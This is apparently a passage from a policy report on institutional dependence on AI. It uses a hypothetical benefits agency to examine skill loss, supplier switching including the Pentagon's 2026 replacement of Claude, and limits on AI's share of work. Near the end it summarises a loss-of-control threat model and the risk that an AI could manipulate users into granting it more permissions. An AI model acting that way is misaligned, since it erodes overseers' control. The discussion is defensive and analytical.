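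Ransomware attacks on hospitals have probably killed some patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) examined older Americans treated at hospitals that had been attacked. These hospitals treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100, and the study estimates 42 to 67 extra deaths between 2016 and 2021. Attacks can also disable scanners and laboratory equipment, so the return to working on paper may explain only part of the increase.

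A written procedure was often not enough. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen et al., 2018) found 76 reports of safety incidents while electronic records were unavailable. In 46 per cent of them, staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow it. They successfully carried out a procedure in only 28 per cent. Incident reports over-represent the days when things went wrong, but these suggest that hospitals had rehearsed too little.

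These hospitals had lost their records and some of their equipment, but they still had the doctors and nurses who made the decisions, an advantage the benefits agency lacks by year 6.

### Returning for good

Permanent returns to older methods are rarer, but the best-known one went surprisingly well. By 2006, around nine in ten Dutch voters used voting computers. That October, a campaign group called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers showed on television that someone with a few minutes' access to a machine could replace its chips and change the results. The government withdrew another manufacturer's machines weeks before the November election because outsiders could pick up radio signals that revealed how people voted. Amsterdam went back to paper and pencil in time for that election, and in 2008 the government chose paper for the whole country.

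The Netherlands returned to paper ballots because of the risk of rigging, without evidence that any Dutch election had been rigged. It could do so easily because most of the fallback still existed. Dutch law treated the paper ballot as the normal method and the computer as an approved alternative. Voters knew how to use a pencil, and poll workers could learn to count ballots in an evening and had to count them only on election day. Deciding benefit claims, by contrast, takes longer to learn and has to be done all year.

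Companies have brought people back too. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and that the company would recruit people again. The reversal was partial, since Klarna kept the assistant and guaranteed customers a person to talk to without restoring the old workforce.

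The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its planned job cuts sooner. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union replied that calls were rising and managers were answering phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it still needed the jobs and let the staff keep them.

Both companies could correct their mistake easily because customers or staff noticed it quickly and many people could still do the work. An agency whose officers left four years ago has to find people who remember a job that no other employer offers.

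### How fast skill fades

Officers who remain with the agency can also lose the ability to work without AI. Airline pilots are a good test, because automation has done most of their routine flying for decades. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Their instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

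That result is discouraging for the agency, because its officers' work is almost all thinking tasks. An officer who has approved AI drafts for four years can probably still fill in the form, but may no longer notice hints of an unassessed disability.

In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors. The crew lost control and all 228 people on board died. French investigators noted that the pilots had no practical training in flying by hand at high altitude. In safety alerts in 2013 and 2017, the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly manually when the workload is low. The advice is not binding, but it shows how to schedule practice for times when mistakes are easiest to correct.

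Skill may fade much faster in other work. A 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland compared the examinations they did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28 to 22 per cent in about three months. The doctors were also busier afterwards, which may explain some of the drop.

### The enrichment paradox

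Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned findings like these into a mathematical model of how delegation destroys skill. Its first equation is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The first part of the equation represents learning, which happens at a rate α and only through the tasks people still do themselves. People learn slowly when they know almost nothing and again when they near mastery. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets a complete beginner start learning. The second part represents forgetting, which happens at a rate β on the tasks people delegate.

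In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when their colleagues delegate. This creates a feedback loop in which people who delegate lose skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps and found that more capable AI could leave people less skilled. When K, their measure of AI capability, was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. Average skill fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. By comparing AI and expert scores on professional tests, the researchers estimated that GPT-4 was at 0.86 in March 2023, slightly past the steepest part of the decline.

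They also simulated rules that make people do some tasks without AI. At a K of 0.90, doing 20 per cent of tasks this way raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which the paper describes as "92% more capability" but is still less than a third of full skill. The paper treats 0.5 as the minimum for resilience, which the simulated people reached only when they did 40 per cent of tasks without AI.

Only some of these results come from data:

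| Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Forgetting rates in four fields | Fitted, with one data point for each field |
| School mathematics scores in 15 countries | Fitted to 102 results, with internet use standing in for delegation |
| Collapse near a K of 0.85 | Simulated |
| 92 per cent more skill from 20 per cent practice | Simulated |
| Slow recovery after people stop using AI | Calculated from the equation |

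The forgetting rates are weak evidence for the model, because one can choose a rate to match any single decline. They also vary widely. At the fitted rates, an endoscopist who delegated everything would lose half of the skill in 35 weeks, and a pilot would in 29 years. The education figure may not measure forgetting, because the students it comes from may have learned less in the first place. After using GPT-4, they scored 17 per cent lower without it than classmates who had never had it.

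The school scores test only the first equation, but the threshold depends on the second. Average scores in rich countries fell by 28 points between 2003 and 2022, with 17 of those points lost after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures. Park and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes of the decline and call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

The threshold may depend partly on how the simulation begins. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI above that level is better than most of them from the first step. Without random variation, the stable state in which people keep their skill disappears only when K reaches 1. The feedback loop is plausible, but the 0.85 threshold is not a sound basis for regulation.

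The paper also claims, with even weaker support, that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. In one place it estimates 2,000 time steps to go from no skill to half, and in another it gives a recovery time of 78. Solving the equation with no delegation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. The model also leaves out the shortcut of hiring people who learned the skill elsewhere. Recovery in practice could still be slow, as it is for the benefits agency, but mainly because training places and teachers are scarce.

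The 20 per cent figure fails a similar check. Setting dH/dt to zero gives the level at which skill settles for a fixed amount of practice. With the learning and forgetting rates that best fit the school scores, people would have to do 38 per cent of tasks themselves to keep half their skill, and doing 20 per cent would leave them with about 4 per cent of their skill. The learning rate is so uncertain that the share needed to keep half could be anywhere from 17 to 50 per cent. These rates describe schoolchildren, so an agency would have to measure its own staff's rates.

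The simulation also gives everyone the same amount of practice, which may be the wrong way to organise it. If one officer in five always worked without AI, the first equation implies that those officers would approach full skill. The agency would then have a small group of experts instead of a whole staff at less than a third of full skill. The holdout already provides such a group, and its officers could train new recruits. The agency would have to rotate people through the group, or it would lose the skill when those officers retired.

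Accidental outages cause too little downtime to replace planned practice. In another simulation at a K of 0.90, AI failures raised final skill from 0.127 to 0.346, but only when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time. Microsoft's outage lasted about a day, less than 0.3 per cent of a year.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including systems for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. One of the Act's explanatory recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that overseers need "the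 necessary competence, training and authority".

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as an optional part of the technical design that can make a system robust. Neither article requires an institution to keep enough trained people to do the work after somebody presses the stop button, so the benefits agency could have a working button and only 20 officers.

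These requirements do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. The first group was originally due to comply in August 2026. The amendment that moved the dates received final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The dates moved partly because the technical standards were not ready. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that they mainly bought time.

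The US government's rules for its own agencies took effect sooner. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They must also offer human review to people it affects and, where practicable, include a fail-safe. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

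The memorandum comes closer to requiring a fallback than the EU's articles do, because an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these conditions unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. An agency that cannot work without the system has a strong reason to ask for a waiver. Requiring agencies to show each year how they would work without the system would make waivers harder to justify.

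### Where the AI is much better than people

A fallback can do harm. Suppose officers decide 10 per cent of claims wrongly and the AI only 3 per cent. A holdout of 10,000 claims a year would then produce 700 extra wrong decisions. If officers handled 20 per cent of the caseload to keep in practice, the extra errors would rise to 2,800, more than the 2,000 premature closures a year that the AI's bias causes. An official would struggle to justify those errors to the affected claimants on the grounds that officers needed the practice.

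Officers can do much of their practice without putting claimants at risk. Pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, and officers could similarly decide copies of real claims before seeing the AI's answer. The agency would pay for their time, but the AI's decision would stand unless a reviewer found a reason to change it. Officers may take less care when nothing depends on their answer, so they would still need some real cases, which could be of the kinds that people decide about as well as the AI.

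The 3 per cent figure is also suspect because it counts only the errors that somebody can recognise. The agency's AI looked better than officers for years because the measures did not include eviction or debt. The objection is therefore strongest where the right answer appears quickly and nobody disputes it, as when a biopsy confirms a scan result. It is much weaker where harm takes years to appear, which is also where value errors are hardest to find.

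Some people see the loss of skill as a fair exchange because AI frees workers to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. When people spent the time they saved on the second skill, their average ability rose slightly above the starting level. The benefit disappeared once the AI was good at both skills. This result also comes from a simulation, but the agency can easily check whether its former officers now do work that the AI cannot, and whether any of that work would help if the AI had to be withdrawn.

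When people make many more mistakes than the AI, returning to work without AI would be the wrong way to fix a small value error. At the error rates above, moving the whole caseload back to officers would prevent 2,000 premature closures a year but add 14,000 wrong decisions. The agency would still want some officers to investigate the problem, decide the claims it affects and keep urgent payments going, but it would need a better AI for most of the work. It might have to get one from another supplier, if it can take its data and instructions with it.

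## Data portability and changing AI suppliers

Switching suppliers would let the benefits agency keep most of its work automated and avoid the years of recruitment that a return to officers requires. The agency would still have to move everything it had built around the old model, some of which it may not own. Switching would correct the value error only if the new supplier's model didn't have the same error.

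### What has to move

The agency's system has many parts besides the model, and some travel much better than others:

| Part of the system | Can the agency take it? | What it needs at the new supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Source data, such as payslips and medical reports | Yes, if the agency kept copies | A check that nothing is missing |
| Case records | Usually, though a bare score means little elsewhere | Conversion, and links to the source data |
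| Instructions | Yes, if the contract gives the agency the text | Rewriting and testing |
| Tests | Yes | A fresh run, with answers that people have checked |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes, if the agency supplied it | New training |
| Fine-tuned model | Rarely | A replacement |
| Agent workflows | Only as a description of the steps | New connections and permissions |
| Stored memory | Sometimes, as text | A new search index |
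| Security approvals | No | A new review |

Instructions are easy to copy to a new model, but they may not have the same effect. Suppose the agency tells the system to close a case when the evidence is sufficient. The old model closed cases even when a payslip was missing, but the new one might write to the claimant every time. The agency can find out only by testing the new model.

Stored memory is harder to move. A system that looks up past cases usually searches embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. If the new supplier uses a different embedding model, its software can't search the old lists, because each model produces different numbers for the same passage. The agency can have the embeddings recomputed at little expense if it has the original text.

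An agent workflow is a series of steps the AI carries out by itself, such as fetching a tax record, comparing it with a claim and drafting a letter. The agency can write the steps down, but somebody has to reconnect each one to the agency's other software.

Fine-tuning means training a supplier's model further on a customer's own examples, and customers can seldom take the result away. If W is a table of the original model's weights, the fine-tuned table is

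W′ = W + ΔW

where ΔW is the change produced by the customer's examples. The customer may have paid for ΔW, but W is usually a trade secret, and anyone who had both W′ and ΔW could work it out.

The supplier could hand over only ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. Low-rank adaptation, a common method, stores this change compactly, so changing a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers, might take only about 131,000. But the change works only with the weights it was trained on. Adding it to another company's model would produce nonsense, or be impossible if the tables were different sizes. If a model's maker publishes the weights, the agency could fine-tune the model and keep it. With any other model, the agency should keep the training examples and expect to train again.

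### What the law gives a departing customer

The best-known right to portability is little use to the agency. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets people obtain personal data they have provided to an organisation and take it elsewhere in a machine-readable format. The right belongs to individuals, so the agency can't use it against its supplier. Claimants can't use it against the agency either, because it covers only data that an organisation processes with the person's consent or under a contract with them, and excludes data processed for public tasks. European data protection authorities also read "provided" as excluding anything an organisation infers about someone, such as an AI's score.

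Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud suppliers to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice, and normally to complete the move within the next 30 days. A supplier that can show that the 30-day limit is technically unfeasible may take up to seven months. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. Suppliers may charge only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge at all. These rules probably cover most AI services that run in a supplier's cloud.

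The Data Act still leaves large gaps. Suppliers must export a customer's inputs and outputs but not their own trade secrets, so a customer that switches usually won't get the fine-tuned weights. Sellers of finished software don't have to ensure that the customer gets equivalent results elsewhere. Services built mostly to one customer's specification, which may include a benefits system, are exempt from several rules, including the ban on switching charges. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules further for custom-made services under older contracts.

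Banks, insurers and other financial firms have to meet a stricter standard under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. They must have an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. Each firm must identify alternatives, plan how to transfer the service and its data, and test the plan. It has to be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or giving clients a worse service.

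DORA doesn't apply to a benefits agency, but its requirement to test is worth copying. Once a year, the agency could give another supplier 2,000 old claims with the documents and instructions, and measure how long it takes to get usable drafts.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22 on how US federal agencies buy AI, alongside M-25-21. M-25-22 covers contracts that agencies have put out to tender since about the start of October 2025, and older contracts when agencies extend them. Agencies must seek terms that protect them from lock-in, such as knowledge transfer and the portability of data and models. Suppliers may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it did not govern the Pentagon's classified use of AI.

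The contract has to provide most of what these laws leave out. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* suggests that customers who can't take the model itself can ask for items such as instructions, test results, logs and a description of every workflow. The law firm also recommends a defined transition period, agreed rates for the supplier's help, and a duty to cooperate with the replacement supplier. Customers have the most leverage before they sign, so that is the time to work out what they would need to switch within 90 to 180 days.

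### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense changed AI suppliers in 2026, during a war with Iran. Until early that year, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked the defence contractor Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, worried that the software might fail or refuse to work in the next conflict, and warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the department had no alternative.

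The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced he was labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring military contractors from doing business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The formal designation followed on 3 March.

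A source close to Palantir described replacing the model itself as simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Getting the replacement approved was likely to take longer. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. The head of a government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times.

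Developers also expected to lose the agents they had built around Claude to search large datasets. Palantir's Maven system, which provides intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used instructions and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff went back to querying data by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Others delayed switching because they were still using Claude or expected the two sides to settle. Contractors had to decide whether to leave in a way that would let them return quickly.

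The switch took longer than the six months Trump had allowed but less time than the contractor had estimated. On 10 September, about two weeks after that deadline, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, a little over seven months after the order, the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

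Officials and the BBC's sources gave conflicting accounts of Maven. Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But according to 吳, several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October for intelligence analysis and finding targets, which is the kind of work Maven does, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had moved its own software while connected tools still relied on Claude. Michael also had an interest in making the switch look quick.

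Orders from the president and the defence secretary probably explain much of the speed. One official told reporters that staff complied because nobody wanted to end their career over the matter. Rival suppliers were also eager to take the work, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the blacklisting. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations and blocked the government-wide ban, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By then most of the classified work had moved. A president would be unlikely to demand that a benefits agency change supplier after it discovered premature closures.

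The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI, mainly OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. This suggests that a large institution can change suppliers in well under a year, but not that it could return to working without AI. Kahn worried that staff who had learned to look for Claude's mistakes would at first miss those of its replacement. An agency correcting a value error also has to worry that the replacement will repeat the old mistakes. The Pentagon did not need to check for this, because it objected to the limits Anthropic set on Claude's use and not to a flaw in Claude's answers.

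### Whether the next model makes the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues, who found that models often share wrong answers, also measured how much this depends on whether the models come from the same company. On the leaderboard where agreement averaged 60 per cent, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than equally accurate models from different companies. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, agreement averaged 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random guessing, and being from the same company added about seven points.

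In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Switching from one to the other would have changed little for a customer.

Deciding claims is more like rating job applicants than answering quiz questions. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of roughly 0.65, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. The researchers then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a different model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants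 may have been poor candidates for any employer, but others may have lost out because the models made the same mistakes.

Different models can also err in the same direction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini all overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Switching from one of these models to another could have reduced the bias or as much as doubled it, but would not have removed it.

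Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, co-written by a researcher from the original study, reanalysed the leaderboard data to account for differences in difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why that result is hard to interpret. When the analysis covered only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the excess agreement almost disappeared, because the method counted any question they all got wrong as hard. The excess agreement reappeared as other companies' models were added. If every model on the market had the same weakness, this method would have trouble detecting it.

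Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify models that fail differently. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers using file compression, since answers with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then tested the models on ten sets of questions with known answers. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, though the calculation doesn't fully account for hard questions.

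An agency could use the compression test to draw up a shortlist, because the test needs only the models' answers, but should not rely on it to make the final choice. The test's link with shared errors was weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.2, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves results.

### Whether suppliers' values differ

Studies that measure values directly give conflicting evidence. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, multiple-choice questions about dilemmas posted on Reddit. Each option expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. The researchers counted how often each model chose each of ten values, and found a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair of models. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

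This comparison suggests that changing supplier may not help a user escape a value error, but it probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Each person answered about 110 questions, while each model answered thousands, so chance made the people's results vary more. The average for people also matched the average for models at 0.99, which suggests that the results partly reflect which options were sensible. Two models can also choose a value equally often but in different cases.

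Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found much more variety. They generated about 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two worthwhile values, and tested 12 models from four companies. On more than 70,000 of the requests, the models' answers differed substantially. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models efficiency. Because the researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, their count doesn't show how often models disagree in ordinary work. But a model that favours efficiency could make an error much like the agency's, and changing supplier might then help.

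Models from different suppliers can share a bias. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that companies' models differed in how much weight they gave to moral considerations such as loyalty. But most models gave more weight than a sample of American adults did to the considerations liberals tend to stress, and less to those conservatives tend to stress. At every major company, more advanced models were further from the human average.

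Suppliers' models may therefore have a broadly similar outlook but resolve difficult conflicts differently. Choosing between a quick decision and a letter asking for a missing payslip is one such conflict, so switching suppliers has a reasonable chance of changing the agency's error, though it could also make it worse. The first two of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the agency would have to test the ones now on sale.

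### Testing a replacement on old claims

By year 6 the agency has a large set of old claims with known consequences, which no supplier's test provides. Testing a candidate model only on the claims that the old AI closed too early would make almost any candidate look good, because that test can reveal the old AI's mistakes but none of the candidate's own.

A random sample of old claims is much fairer. Suppose the old AI closed 700 of 10,000 sampled claims too early. The candidate would have closed 450 of those too early as well, plus another 230 that the old AI had rightly kept open. Its total of 680 is so close to 700 that the difference could easily be chance. The agency would be paying for a new supplier that changes which people are harmed without clearly reducing how many.

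The agency could also pass the old error on to its new supplier. The old AI drafted nearly all of the agency's 1.2 million past decisions, so a model trained on them would learn to close cases early. If the agency uses those decisions as the answer key when it tests new models, a more careful model will lose marks each time it waits for a payslip. The agency should label every past decision with who or what made it, and train and test new models only on answers that people have checked against what later happened to the claimant.

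### What the agency should keep in its own hands

The agency should keep its own copies of the source documents, the instructions and every change to them, the tests, and the examples it used for fine-tuning. It should store them in formats that ordinary software can open, and check each year that someone outside the supplier can use them.

Above all, the agency should keep a record of every decision. Each record should include the documents as they stood on the day, the version of the model, the instructions in force, the AI's recommendation and reasons, and the name of any officer who approved it. It can add debt and eviction data later. At 5 megabytes a claim, six years of records would take up about 6 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

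Good records make past errors much faster to correct. If the AI recommended closing a quarter of all claims, it closed about 300,000 in six years. Reviewing them all at the rate officers decide new claims would take 100 officers six years. But if the agency could identify from its records 60,000 closures that involved a missing payslip or a disability nobody had assessed, the same officers could review those in a little over a year, and would probably find most of the 12,000 people the agency is looking for.

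The agency has to keep its records for longer than harms take to come to light. Data protection law discourages organisations from holding personal data longer than they need it, so the agency might reasonably delete files two years after closing a case. If it did, by year 6 it would have destroyed the evidence for about two-thirds of the people its AI had harmed. It could instead keep the files until even the slowest serious harm is likely to have surfaced and been investigated, and strictly limit who may open them.

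Changing suppliers puts these records at risk. Morgan Lewis recommends requiring a departing supplier to delete the customer's data and certify the deletion. This protects claimants' privacy, but it could also erase the only logs of how the old model reached its decisions. Before requesting deletion, the agency should copy the logs and make sure it can read them without the old supplier's software.

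## Limits on how far an institution depends on AI

The benefits agency could keep excellent records, have a second supplier ready, and still employ almost nobody who can decide a claim without AI. A dependence limit requires the agency to keep some work away from AI, or from a single supplier, even while everything seems to be going well.

### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a ceiling on the share of work that AI does. If the agency caps AI at 80 per cent of its 200,000 claims, 80 officers decide the other 40,000 and stay in daily practice. Defining AI work is harder. It is better to count every claim on which the officer saw the AI's recommendation before reaching a view. If approving the AI's draft counted as a human decision, the agency could report that its AI decides nothing. The ceiling should also apply to each type of claim separately. Otherwise the agency could give officers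 the 40,000 simplest files and soon have nobody who can judge a disability claim. The software that distributes claims can enforce the ceiling by sending a random share of each type to officers, and an auditor can check its logs.

A cap on one supplier's share of the work would have helped the Pentagon, which had only Claude for classified work when it fell out with Anthropic. The agency should measure this share by the underlying model, because two companies may sell products built on the same one. Its contracts must therefore require suppliers to name the model and report any change. If one supplier handles 60 per cent of claims and another 40 per cent, the second must be able to grow by 150 per cent to replace the first, and the agency should test whether it can. If the agency splits the claims at random, it can also compare the two systems as they run. When one closes noticeably more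 claims than the other, the agency can investigate years before the debt records arrive.

The agency can also reserve some decisions for people, such as ruling on appeals or closing a claim when evidence is missing. It can enforce this by denying the AI's account permission to make those decisions, and check compliance by using the logs to see whether officers opened an AI draft before deciding.

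The last kind of limit requires the agency to get approval from someone outside its management before taking steps it cannot readily undo. These steps include closing the last office that works without AI, deleting original documents, and dismissing the people who train new officers. A workable rule is to require approval for any step that would take more than a year to reverse. Managers could get around this by dismissing officers ten at a time, since the agency can replace ten within weeks, so the rule should also set a minimum number of trained officers, such as 100. An audit office would be better suited to decide on approval than the finance department, which benefits from the savings immediately.

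This ban would probably have been the most helpful measure for the hypothetical agency, because its managers would have had to explain in year 2 how the agency would cope if it had to stop using the AI.

### Shelby's matrix

Limits cost money, so an institution has to decide which uses of AI need them. Shelby offers a method for British financial firms that would suit most large organisations. The firm first lists every AI component that each important service relies on, including those inside purchased products. It then rates each component's criticality (how badly the service would suffer if the component failed) and substitutability. A component is substitutable if another model or supplier could take over within an acceptable time, degradable if the service could carry on at a lower level without AI, and irreducible if neither is possible.

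The ratings produce four tiers. Tier 1 is for critical components that are irreducible, and Tier 2 for critical ones that the firm could replace or do without for a while. Less critical components go in Tier 3 if they are irreducible and Tier 4 if they are easy to replace. Three of the agency's functions would fall as follows from year 2:

| Function | If the AI fails | Tier | What Shelby's method recommends |
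|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding claims | Claimants wait, and too few officers remain to take over | 1 | Tell the board, plan an exit and work to create an alternative |
| Searching old case files | Daily work goes on, but nothing else can assemble the files | 3 | Contain it, and watch for it becoming critical |
| Translating letters | The agency uses another translation tool | 4 | Ordinary monitoring |

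In year 0, deciding claims belonged in Tier 2 because officers could still take the work back. It moved to Tier 1 when the agency dismissed the officers, even though the AI hadn't changed. Shelby sees the same danger with a bank's customer service assistant, because the bank may be tempted to shrink the call centre that serves as its fallback. The agency should therefore redo the ratings whenever it changes its staffing. The search tool can also change tier, since it hardly matters until year 6, when the agency has to find 12,000 people in its old files.

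The matrix is less useful for finding value errors, because it ranks components by what happens when they fail. A translation tool that made the paragraph about appeals sound slightly discouraging could harm claimants a great deal without threatening the service, but it would be in Tier 4, which gets the least attention.

Shelby partly addresses this problem by including a limit on errors in the impact tolerance, so that a firm switches to its fallback when the model exceeds that limit. The agency could set its limit at a premature-closure rate half a percentage point above its officers' rate. To detect a gap that small, its holdout would need about 20,000 claims, or two years' worth, since it needs about 5,000 to detect a one-point gap. Shelby also concedes that a firm will struggle to monitor a model it reaches only through a supplier's interface, since the supplier may change the version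 without notice.

Shelby's most important claim is that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight counts only if the people are in post, can still do the work and practise it often enough. A ceiling on AI's share of the work helps because the people who would take over already decide claims every day. Where no fallback is possible, Shelby recommends planning an exit and putting a layer of software between the institution's programs and the model, so that the institution can switch to another supplier's model. The recommendations are sensible, but Shelby supports them with stylised examples and has not tested the method on real firms.

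### Restricting contexts and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes restricting an AI system's deployment context (the task and the setting), affordances (the tools and resources it can reach) and permissions (what it may do with them). It focuses on these because operators can set them today, whereas researchers do not yet understand which capabilities and tendencies would lead an AI to escape control.

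The agency's AI needs access to case files to draft decisions. It probably doesn't need access to the payments system, and it can write letters without permission to send them. These restrictions would stop the AI from closing claims by itself, but they protect less against a value error, because a biased draft can still persuade the officer who reads it.

Stix and colleagues warn that society is likely to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could obtain, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control. Misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger that loss, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They recommend holding this state in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, emergency plans and rules about acceptable deployments.

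The argument is theoretical. Stix and colleagues think society will very likely face such a threat at some point, but they give no numerical estimate of the risk. They also leave out gradual disempowerment, which is closer to the agency's situation. Still, their idea of a vulnerable state is useful because it describes the period before any harm occurs. The agency was in a similar state from year 2 to year 6. A limit has to apply during that period, even though that is when it looks most like a waste of money.

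Permissions also tend to grow because each extra one saves somebody time. Stix and colleagues add that a future AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. The agency should have somebody who does not work with the system every day decide whether to expand its permissions.

### The case for a ceiling over a tax

A government could limit an institution's use of AI with a ceiling, or it could tax each additional use and let the institution decide how much is worth paying for. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) makes a formal case for a ceiling. In its model, a developer expands a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and learns privately about which it is as it expands. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case. That rule charges a fixed fee for taking part, adds no charge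 for expanding up to a set level, and prohibits expansion beyond it.

An example with invented numbers shows why a tax can fail. A supplier chooses the percentage of claims, l, that its AI handles. If the AI is beneficial, the supplier and the public each gain l points. If it is harmful, the supplier loses l points and the public loses

l + 0.02l²

The squared term makes widespread harm disproportionately bad. Suppose the AI has a 60 per cent chance of being beneficial. The supplier then gains an average of 0.2 points for each percentage point of claims the AI handles, so it wants the AI to handle all of them, which would cause an average loss to the public of 60 points.

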